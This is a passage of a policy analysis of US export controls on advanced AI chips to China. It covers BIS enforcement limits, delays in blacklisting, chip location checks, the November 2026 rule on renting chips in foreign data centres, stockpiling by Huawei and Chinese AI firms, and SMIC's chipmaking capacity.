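BIS has roughly 500 to 600 employees for all its work, including licensing, rule-writing and enforcement on goods unrelated to chips. It carried out about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, a record at the time. Only about a dozen of its officers were stationed abroad. Grunewald and Fist found that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

If each check took that officer three working days, including travel and paperwork, the officer could complete about 80 a year. Malaysia alone had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, and 55 of them were operating, according to Faisal. BIS also uses visiting agents and embassy staff, but they too have other products to check.

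Congress raised the agency's budget by roughly $44 million, to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, a total still below the Applied Materials penalty. Hiring inspectors with the language skills and technical knowledge to examine a server room also takes time. The November rule has added licence applications for five countries, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned whether the agency can enforce it.

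### Why listings come late

A reseller can replace a listed company far faster than BIS can list the replacement. The new company starts with no record of suspicious purchases, so suppliers have little to find when they check it. The Affiliates Rule would not help much if the new company's real owners stay hidden.

Megaspeed began importing chips in June 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to it about a year later, and BIS took another 17 months to list it. Nvidia's decision therefore probably did more than the listing to stop new chips from reaching Megaspeed. The listing mainly prevents other suppliers from taking Nvidia's place.

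A lack of evidence was probably not the only cause of the delay, since Nvidia had apparently seen enough to stop selling by June 2025. The Justice Department's criminal investigation may have held BIS back, because prosecutors often prefer not to alert a suspect. Politics probably mattered too. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) confirms, citing Reuters, that BIS listed nobody from October 2025 until the Megaspeed entries. That gap began with the trade truce with China.

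Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. A general deadline of this kind would help with cases that officials already know about, but it would not help them find new intermediaries sooner. It could also lead to more mistakes, which are hard to undo once a company is listed.

In June 2024, BIS added to the Entity List eight Hong Kong addresses that shell companies had used to send goods to Russia. A new company at one of these addresses faces the same licence requirement as a listed company. This makes replacing a shell company slightly more expensive, but the next one can rent an office elsewhere, and the requirement also applies to honest tenants at a listed address.

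### Chip location checks

Another proposal is to have chips report their approximate location. Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describe a way to check a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

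Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip is supposed to be across the border in Johor. If the reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within about 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner.

Location checks are attractive to BIS, which has few inspectors, because it could send them to data centres whose chips had failed a check or stopped responding. The checks depend on the secret key staying inside the chip, and a chip might also stop responding because of a fault or because its owner keeps it offline. Nvidia developed location software in late 2025, which suggests that the idea is practical, at least for newer chips, but the software is optional and will not catch customers who decline to use it.

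Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking and remote shutdown features, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that foreign buyers would lose trust in American chips. The concern about trust is real, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, partly because of the American proposals. But a location check does not need a remote off switch, so critics should not equate the two.

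Location checks would work best against the servers in the Texas and Manhattan cases, which allegedly left the country where their buyer was supposed to use them. The checks would do little about the other kinds of intermediary. Apex could rent chips in Malaysia and all of them would pass. Huawei had no reason to put an American tracking feature in the processors that Sophgo ordered from TSMC.

### Rewards for informants

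The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would reward people who report export violations with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fine. At those rates, an informant in a case like the one against Applied Materials could earn roughly $25 million to $76 million.

Rewards would encourage reports from people who know things that BIS cannot learn from customs records, such as a technician who sees servers leave a data centre or an accountant who notices a strange customer. They would help detect violations involving equipment and foundry orders as well as resale. The programme would cost far less to run than hiring enough inspectors to visit every site.

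A small shell company may have no money left to pay a fine, so a tipster's percentage of that fine may be worth little. People therefore have the strongest incentive to report large manufacturers and distributors that ignored warning signs. A fund that paid fixed rewards for seized chips, even when BIS collected no fine, would attract more tips about shell companies. BIS would also need investigators to check the tips, including false ones.

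Rewards look like the easiest of these remedies to justify, and location checks are worth requiring if engineers can make them reliable without a remote shutdown feature. Neither was in force as a general requirement by early December 2026. Pereira reported in late November that members of both parties were trying to attach export-control bills to the annual defence legislation.

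## Renting restricted chips in data centres abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese AI developer could use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling any, by renting time on them in another country. Its engineers would log in from Beijing to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, upload their code and training data, and start the job. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and when training ended the engineers downloaded the finished model, which is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

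Training data can be much bulkier. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown with suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers.

Export controls apply when an item moves or changes hands, and renting a chip in a data centre involves neither. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions still stood when BIS began to control AI chips in 2022.

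### What listed and unlisted firms could rent

In May 2026 a US government memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips such as the B200 to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Even a Chinese firm that was not on the Entity List, such as Tencent, could not buy B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that owned them.

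Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, could probably rent restricted chips abroad too. Its listing requires a licence for items subject to the EAR, and BIS had said that computing capacity was not such an item. A data centre operator had to be more careful with Zhipu than with an unlisted firm, since letting it download controlled software would have been an export to a listed firm. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if they knew a data centre would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An SDN listing would have barred American operators from renting any computing capacity to Zhipu.

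In the November rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some operators could face penalties for arrangements they had thought were lawful.

### How much Chinese developers relied on it

Public figures cover only individual deals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a Jakarta data centre, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Alibaba's advance payment to Megaspeed was reportedly also for rented computing. Speedmatrix, one of the firms BIS listed with Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to a *New York Times* report cited in a photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation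 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The best-documented case is Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", which are Blackwell products, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Kratsios called this a breach of US export rules. ChinaTechNews reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, though Nvidia's chief executive argued at the time for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it.

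Kratsios made two allegations, and the first is legally much stronger. If Moonshot acquired the servers, somebody almost certainly needed a licence to supply them. If it only rented time on GB300s belonging to a Thai company, BIS's own opinions suggest the rental was lawful. His post gave no evidence for either allegation.

In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that Moonshot was seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted the chips for inference (running finished models for users) but also asked about training clusters.

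It also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but dropped the deal in the week BIS announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. One market index put the rental price of a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, at $7.19 an hour in November. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, or about 800 for three years.

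Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The new rule does not cut Moonshot off entirely, but the forecast suggests that the company does not expect Chinese chips to replace that computing soon.

Zhipu may be affected too. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said the computing restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later, and attributed part of the existing delay to American companies' defences against distillation. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for almost two years by then. If a rule on rented chips can delay its next model, the listing had evidently not stopped it from renting them.

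### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 19, 2026, and it took effect that day. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

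The rule controls the chips that go into the data centre and does not define renting itself as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts. The requirement also covers tenants from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

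"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure BIS uses for individual chips. An H200 scores 15,832 and a B200 roughly 36,000, so the limit is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s, or about 42 servers with eight chips each

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data among themselves as a single system. The rule has no *de minimis* exception, so an operator cannot avoid it by building controlled American chips into a foreign-made server.

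The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If an operator bought them for local customers and later wants to rent a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that already had such tenants on November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

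BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos online shops and social media show each user, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could benefit ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country-based requirement if the supplier files monthly reports.

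### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 B200s for a new data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 400 to an AI developer from Shanghai and the rest to Malaysian banks.

The developer's 400 chips score 36,000 each, or 14.4 million in total, which is above the limit. The supplier therefore needs one licence because of the tenant and another because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the developer rents only 300 chips, the total is 10.8 million and the supplier needs only the licence for sending the chips to Malaysia.

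| New B200s and their use | Licence needed because of the tenant? | Licence needed because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor, 400 for a Shanghai AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Johor, 300 for the developer | No | Yes |
| Malaysian operator in Johor, 400 for a Chinese online shop's recommendations | No | Yes |
| American operator in Johor, 400 for the developer | Yes | No |
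| German operator in Frankfurt, 400 for the developer | Yes | No |

The American operator avoids the Malaysian requirement, but the requirement for Chinese tenants still applies because it is worldwide. American cloud companies therefore have an advantage over local competitors in Johor when serving non-Chinese customers.

Suppose the Malaysian operator puts 200 of the developer's chips in Johor and 200 across the strait in Batam, Indonesia. Each group scores 7.2 million. The tenant requirement applies only if the two sites work as a single system, in which case BIS counts 14.4 million.

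### Pressure on countries and operators

BIS threatens to add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List and to temporarily ban them from receiving exports. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures.

An operator in Johor therefore faces much the same choice as a foreign bank under secondary sanctions. It can keep a profitable Chinese customer or protect its access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, as a bank would protect its access to dollars. A large operator that plans to keep expanding has much more to lose than one that built a single data centre for one Chinese tenant, since installed chips keep working even if BIS stops an operator from buying more.

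This rule has a different legal basis from secondary sanctions, because the operator's obligations come from the chips. An operator that rented out only office space could take any Chinese tenant without needing a licence under the rule. Under secondary sanctions, the US government could penalize the same operator solely because of who its tenant was.

Import restrictions come closer to secondary sanctions. They could hurt Malaysian exporters that have never handled an AI chip because their government was slow to act against data centres. Washington would probably have to impose them under trade law, since BIS's export powers do not let it tax or ban a country's goods.

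Malaysia had begun to respond before BIS issued the rule. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the country's trade ministry said Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". The ministry was then investigating whether companies had re-exported chips, which is different from renting them out.

### Objections and replies

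The rule is hardest on operators that cannot tell who ultimately uses their machines. A company may lease a hall of servers to a cloud provider, which rents them to a reseller with a Chinese customer. The rule covers such indirect access, and BIS expects suppliers and operators to investigate indirect ownership and control. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. It also considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity worth raising with BIS. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

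Operators could also lose customers. Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 later in November. The rule may explain some of that drop, but the drop is small enough that operators can probably find other customers for much of the capacity.

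Supporters answer that a control on chips makes little sense if the same Chinese company can use them remotely from Beijing. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House, called renting "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. BIS describes the new requirement as "a logical extension of existing controls".

A model trained on rented chips in Johor is as capable as one trained in Shanghai, and its developer can take it home. But renting gives Washington an advantage over exporting, because the operator can cut off a tenant at any time and keep the chips, whereas Nvidia can't recall H200s from a data centre in China. BIS should use its case-by-case reviews to preserve some of that advantage, for instance by licensing rentals to ordinary businesses on condition that operators record what the chips are used for.

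Current policy treats renting more leniently than buying. BIS still presumes it will deny applications to ship B200s to China, but it will consider applications to rent the same chips to Chinese companies abroad on their merits.

### What developers can still use

A tenant can do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 gets the same score as the H200, so a developer could rent 757 of them without exceeding 12 million. Repeating the V3 training run on those chips would take about five months instead of two. Training the newest models this way would be too slow. GLM-5.5, for example, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3.

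Inference is harder to limit than training because a developer can spread it over many small, unconnected data centres, which can answer different users' questions while exchanging little data. Training one large model this way is much less practical because the chips have to share their results constantly. So the rule will probably restrict training more than the sale of finished models.

The rule does not seem to cover American data centres. It requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a US company that buys chips and installs them in Virginia does none of these. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent those chips, although US authorities could investigate an American operator far more easily than one in Johor.

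The recommender exemption may also be difficult to police. The same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model within a day, and an outsider could not tell which they were doing from the number of servers or their location. BIS would need the operator's usage records or an informant.

A developer can also conceal its identity by renting through another company. A Chinese tenant triggers a licence requirement only if the supplier knows, or should know, about it. In the five named countries, a non-American operator has to go through licensing whoever its tenants are, which gives BIS a chance to ask about them. In Europe, BIS may never learn of the sale unless the supplier or operator discovers the tenant and applies for a licence.

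Finally, the rule cannot affect chips that smugglers have already brought into China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that financing documents seen by Bloomberg show Moonshot agreeing in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. The servers' owner, the Beijing drone distributor Lingmeixin, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin. After Bloomberg asked about the records, they no longer mentioned Moonshot.

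The price in the documents was 432 million yuan, about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 percent above the American rate. If developers have to pay that much inside China, they have a strong reason to rent abroad. Tighter rules overseas could push more demand back to smugglers, who could then charge even more.

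## Firms that stockpile before a listing

A firm that expects to lose a supplier can stockpile while sales are still legal, which is cheaper and safer than smuggling. How much it can buy depends largely on how early it learns of the cutoff.

### Sources of warning

US officials usually don't notify a firm before adding it to the Entity List, but they often discuss major restrictions with suppliers, allies and reporters for months beforehand. Some rules also include a grace period, which lets suppliers deliver goods they have already started making.

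Firms can also stockpile when restrictions are phased in. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips between May and August 2020, and CSIS describes a "massive stockpiling effort" in those months. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American equipment restrictions six months late or not at all, and that Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of machines.

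BIS can limit the warning firms get by collecting comments only after a rule takes effect, or by cutting a grace period short. In October 2023, it announced new chip controls with 30 days' notice. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024. Nvidia tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the controls took effect. About a week after the announcement, it disclosed that the government had told it the rules applied immediately.

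The November 2026 rule on remote access came with only three days' official notice, but Chinese developers had expected it. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described firms rushing to rent chips a week before the rule took effect. Signing early may not have helped them much, because the rule also covers customers who were already renting.

### Huawei before September 2020

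Huawei began stockpiling well before its listing in May 2019, probably in part because it had seen ZTE nearly collapse in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations relayed reports that Huawei built up a three-month to one-year supply of chips in late 2018.

According to Huawei's *2019 Annual Report*, the company's inventories and related contract costs grew by 73 percent during 2019, from 96.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion) to 167.4 billion yuan (about $24 billion). Its average stock covered 111 days, up from 77.

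Huawei kept much larger reserves of its most critical parts. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) cites a Nikkei report that by May 2020 the company had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips to last one and a half to two years. It needed these for its base stations and cloud business.

Huawei also needed Tiangang chips, which HiSilicon designed for 5G base stations and TSMC made. According to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral, TSMC increased production in late 2019 and delivered more than two million before the September 2020 cutoff. That was enough to supply Chinese carriers through at least 2021. But Huawei ran short of less important parts, and the Chinese substitutes it used may have made the base stations use more electricity. Huawei promised to pay carriers part of the extra cost.

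Phones were a much harder problem. Huawei had ordered 15 million of its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9000, from TSMC and received 8.8 million before the cutoff, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. An expert cited by Counterpoint Research put the stock at about 10 million, or half a year's shipments. Counterpoint analyst Peter Richardson noted that this assumed Huawei had every other part the phone needed.

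In March 2021 another Counterpoint analyst expected Huawei's chip stockpile to run out by the middle of that year (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*). It lasted about a year longer because Huawei sold Honor, made fewer phones and used licensed 4G chips from Qualcomm. Counterpoint concluded that Huawei had used up its own phone processors by the third quarter of 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2022, *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones*). HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors had fallen from 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to zero (TechNode, 2022).

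Stockpiling was also expensive. Barrett reports that Huawei's cash flow fell by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion, and blames the rush to buy chips. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* shows that inventories hardly changed during 2020, but the company's debts to suppliers fell by about 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). This suggests that much of the cash paid for goods Huawei had bought and received the year before.

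The stockpile of two million chips kept the network business going because it was enough, or nearly enough, for several years of base stations. Phones sold in far larger numbers, so a stockpile could not replace supply from TSMC.

### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

Chinese firms had even more warning of restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported in August 2024 that they had been stockpiling it since early that year. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024.

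On December 2 BIS announced its first country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, but gave suppliers until December 31 to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them in that month. Those 7 million were probably worth over $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Counting other suppliers and routes, Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

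If they are right, more than half of the stockpile arrived after the announcement, so an immediate effective date would have limited it more than keeping the plan secret until December.

### How long a stock lasts

A stock lasts for

T = S / (D − P)

Here S is the stock, D is the amount the firm needs each year, and P is the amount it can still get each year from other sources. The formula applies only when D is greater than P, because otherwise the firm does not need to draw on the stock.

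For China's memory stockpile, S is 13 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, so P is 2 million. Each Ascend 910C uses about eight stacks. D depends on how many processors Huawei wants to build:

| Ascend 910Cs built per year | Stacks needed (D) | Taken from the stock (D − P) | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2 million | None | Indefinitely |
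| 500,000 | 4 million | 2 million | 6.5 years |
| 1 million | 8 million | 6 million | 2.2 years |
| 2 million | 16 million | 14 million | 11 months |

Doubling production from 1 million to 2 million AI processors more than halves the time the memory stockpile lasts, because CXMT supplies the same amount of memory either way. Huawei could make the stockpile last for years, but only by building far fewer processors than China wants.

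The real stock was smaller than 13 million by the end of 2024 because Huawei had already used some of the memory. Other Chinese chip designers needed it too. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025. TrendForce reported that sources had told CSIS of a similar assessment by Huawei, which expected its reserve to cover a full year of production.

Smuggling raises P. Patel and colleagues report that, after the controls took effect, two Asian companies supplied China with non-functional chips that had high-bandwidth memory attached. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they exposed it.

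### Nvidia chips held by AI developers

Stockpiling chips is less risky for AI developers than it was for Huawei, because they can use the chips immediately. If Washington never imposes the expected restriction, they have only bought computers early that they would otherwise have bought the following year.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpiled Nvidia's H20 chips. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia article, reports that they asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, preferably by the end of May 2025. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth when the US government imposed a licence requirement in April. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the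 first quarter.

At about $12,000 per chip, several billion dollars would buy a few hundred thousand H20s. KrASIA puts the H20's computing power for training at roughly a tenth of an H100's, so 300,000 of them would provide only about as much as 30,000 H100s. H20s are more useful for running finished models.

Tencent has described its reserves several times:

- **November 2023:** Its president, Martin Lau, said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations", according to the South China Morning Post.
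- **May 2025:** Lau said it could train models for "a few more generations", in part because smaller groups of chips were giving good results, as Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* reports.
- **November 2025:** Tencent had enough chips for its own use, but the shortage was slowing its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, according to Sun.

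The reserve had apparently not shrunk in 18 months. Tencent kept buying permitted chips, and training a model does not use up processors the way building a phone uses up a Kirin chip. Lau also had good reason to reassure investors. His last statement is the most informative because he admitted that the shortage was costing Tencent revenue. The company had enough chips to continue its existing work but not to grow as fast as it wanted.

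### Losing ground with a full warehouse

The depletion formula misses this problem. A developer's chips can all keep working while its position gets worse, because its rivals keep buying more.

Suppose a Chinese developer and a foreign rival each start with 100 units of computing power. The rival's total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The developer either adds nothing to its original chips or adds 50 percent a year from other sources. These numbers are illustrative.

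| Year | Rival | Developer with a fixed stock | Share of rival's power | Developer growing 50 percent a year | Share of rival's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 40% | 150 | 60% |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 16% | 225 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 | 6.4% | 338 | 22% |

With a fixed stock, the developer's share after t years is 1/2.5ᵗ, which halves about every nine months. After three years, the developer would need almost 16 months to do what the rival could do in one. It could still train better models than before if its methods improved, but the rival could use better methods too.

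Older chips also become more expensive to run relative to new ones. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum power of 700 watts for an H200 and about 1,000 watts for a B200. Leaving out cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt supply could run about 143,000 H200s or 100,000 B200s. The B200s would provide about 1.6 times as much computing power in total, as measured by BIS's performance score. That difference matters less to a developer with plenty of cheap electricity than to one whose data centre has reached the limit of its grid connection.

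Chips in storage do no work, and their computing power falls relative to a rival's. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the growth rate in the example, six months in a warehouse would reduce their relative power by more than a third.

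### Goods that store well and goods that need service

Chips and memory last for years if stored properly. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* found a TSMC-made processor with a packaging date of late August 2020, just before the cutoff, in a laptop that Huawei released more than three years later.

Chipmaking machines also last, but they need spare parts and regular maintenance. A working machine makes new chips every day, so a stockpile of machines adds to P in the formula for as long as the owner can keep them running.

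Chinese factories bought heavily in 2023. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024. The worldwide average price of ASML's machines, excluding extreme ultraviolet models, rose by only about 20 percent. Chinese buyers had therefore moved to much more advanced models. The rise peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off in 2024, after the Netherlands and Japan had tightened their own controls.

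Not all of this was stockpiling, since China was also building many factories for older types of chips. The two are hard to separate because, according to CSIS's industry sources, factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their 14-nanometre equipment at 10 nanometres and below.

Losing service can still hurt a factory full of foreign machines. The October 2022 controls cut off American equipment, parts and maintenance for advanced production, and CSIS reports that the memory maker YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer flash chip, at least temporarily. SMIC improved its 7-nanometre process under the same controls, with technical advice from foreigners who were not US persons. The difference suggests that withdrawing American service is not enough if engineers from other countries keep helping.

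Design software is easy to copy but hard to keep current, and an old copy may not support newer manufacturing processes. American suppliers have not been allowed to renew or update Huawei's licences since 2020. HiSilicon still designed the Mate60 Pro's processor, most likely with pirated American software, according to industry officials who spoke to CSIS.

### Do stockpiles defeat listings?

When the US restricted the H20, an executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that its customers were "very calm" and had not changed their plans to build data centres. The best evidence that this confidence is justified is Huawei's base station business, which its stockpile sustained through the period when the cutoff should have hurt it most.

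Rhodium, writing about memory in December 2024, called stockpiling "a short-term fix". That describes most of these cases, but a short-term fix can be enough if another source of supply is ready before the stock runs out. Huawei's stock of phone processors ran out about a year before SMIC's replacement reached customers in the Mate60 Pro. By contrast, Patel and colleagues credit the processor dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo with sustaining Ascend production through 2024 and 2025, and they expected SMIC to have enough capacity to take over by the end of 2025. They did not expect CXMT to replace foreign memory in time, so they forecast that a memory shortage would leave Huawei with processor dies it could not use.

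A listing does more damage when the target has little time to prepare and no replacement in sight for the goods it would lose. CXMT has had plenty of time to prepare. Patel and colleagues report that it expected a listing in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but BIS left it off the list that December. Its listing has been approved but not yet published, and each month of delay lets it collect more of the ordinary parts and materials that only a listing would block.

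## Domestic chipmaking and the measured effects of listings

A stockpile lasts long enough if Chinese factories can replace what it holds by the time it runs out. As of late 2026, SMIC can probably supply Huawei with enough processor dies for its AI chips, but Chinese memory makers can't yet supply enough high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

### SMIC's N+3 process

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, a refinement of its 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared the Kirin with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on N6, which TSMC has used since 2020. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use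 a TSMC process that fits about 224 million in the same area.

SMIC reaches this density without extreme ultraviolet machines. Its older lithography machines can't print lines closer together than about 80 nanometres in a single pass, but the Kirin's smallest transistor features are about 32 nanometres apart. To make them, SMIC appears to print ridges 128 nanometres apart, coat the sides of each ridge and strip the ridge away. This leaves two lines for every ridge, spaced 64 nanometres apart. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. Each repetition adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

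The phone chip also uses a lot of power. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the manufacturing process and Huawei's core designs.

SMIC does not publish its yields, meaning the share of dies that work. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that yields on N+3 would be too low for data-centre chips, which are much larger than phone chips. A simple model shows why size matters. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is

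Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The defect rates below are illustrative, but the die sizes are real estimates.

| Defects per square centimetre | Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 20% | 7% |

A factory can therefore make money on phone chips with a defect rate that would make large AI chips unprofitable. This is probably why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei's chip plans, notes that the 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Huawei had one version of the 950 in mass production by early 2026, so TechInsights looks too pessimistic about whether SMIC can make such chips at all, though it may still be right about the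 cost.

SMIC seems to have enough manufacturing capacity for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected it to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A standard wafer holds roughly 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 45 percent yield, about 64 of them work, enough for 32 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, which would take some 33,000 wafers, or less than 5 percent of SMIC's annual advanced capacity. Even at a 20 percent yield, they would take only about a tenth. That leaves a wide margin, although phone processors and other customers need much of the rest and not all of the capacity is N+3.

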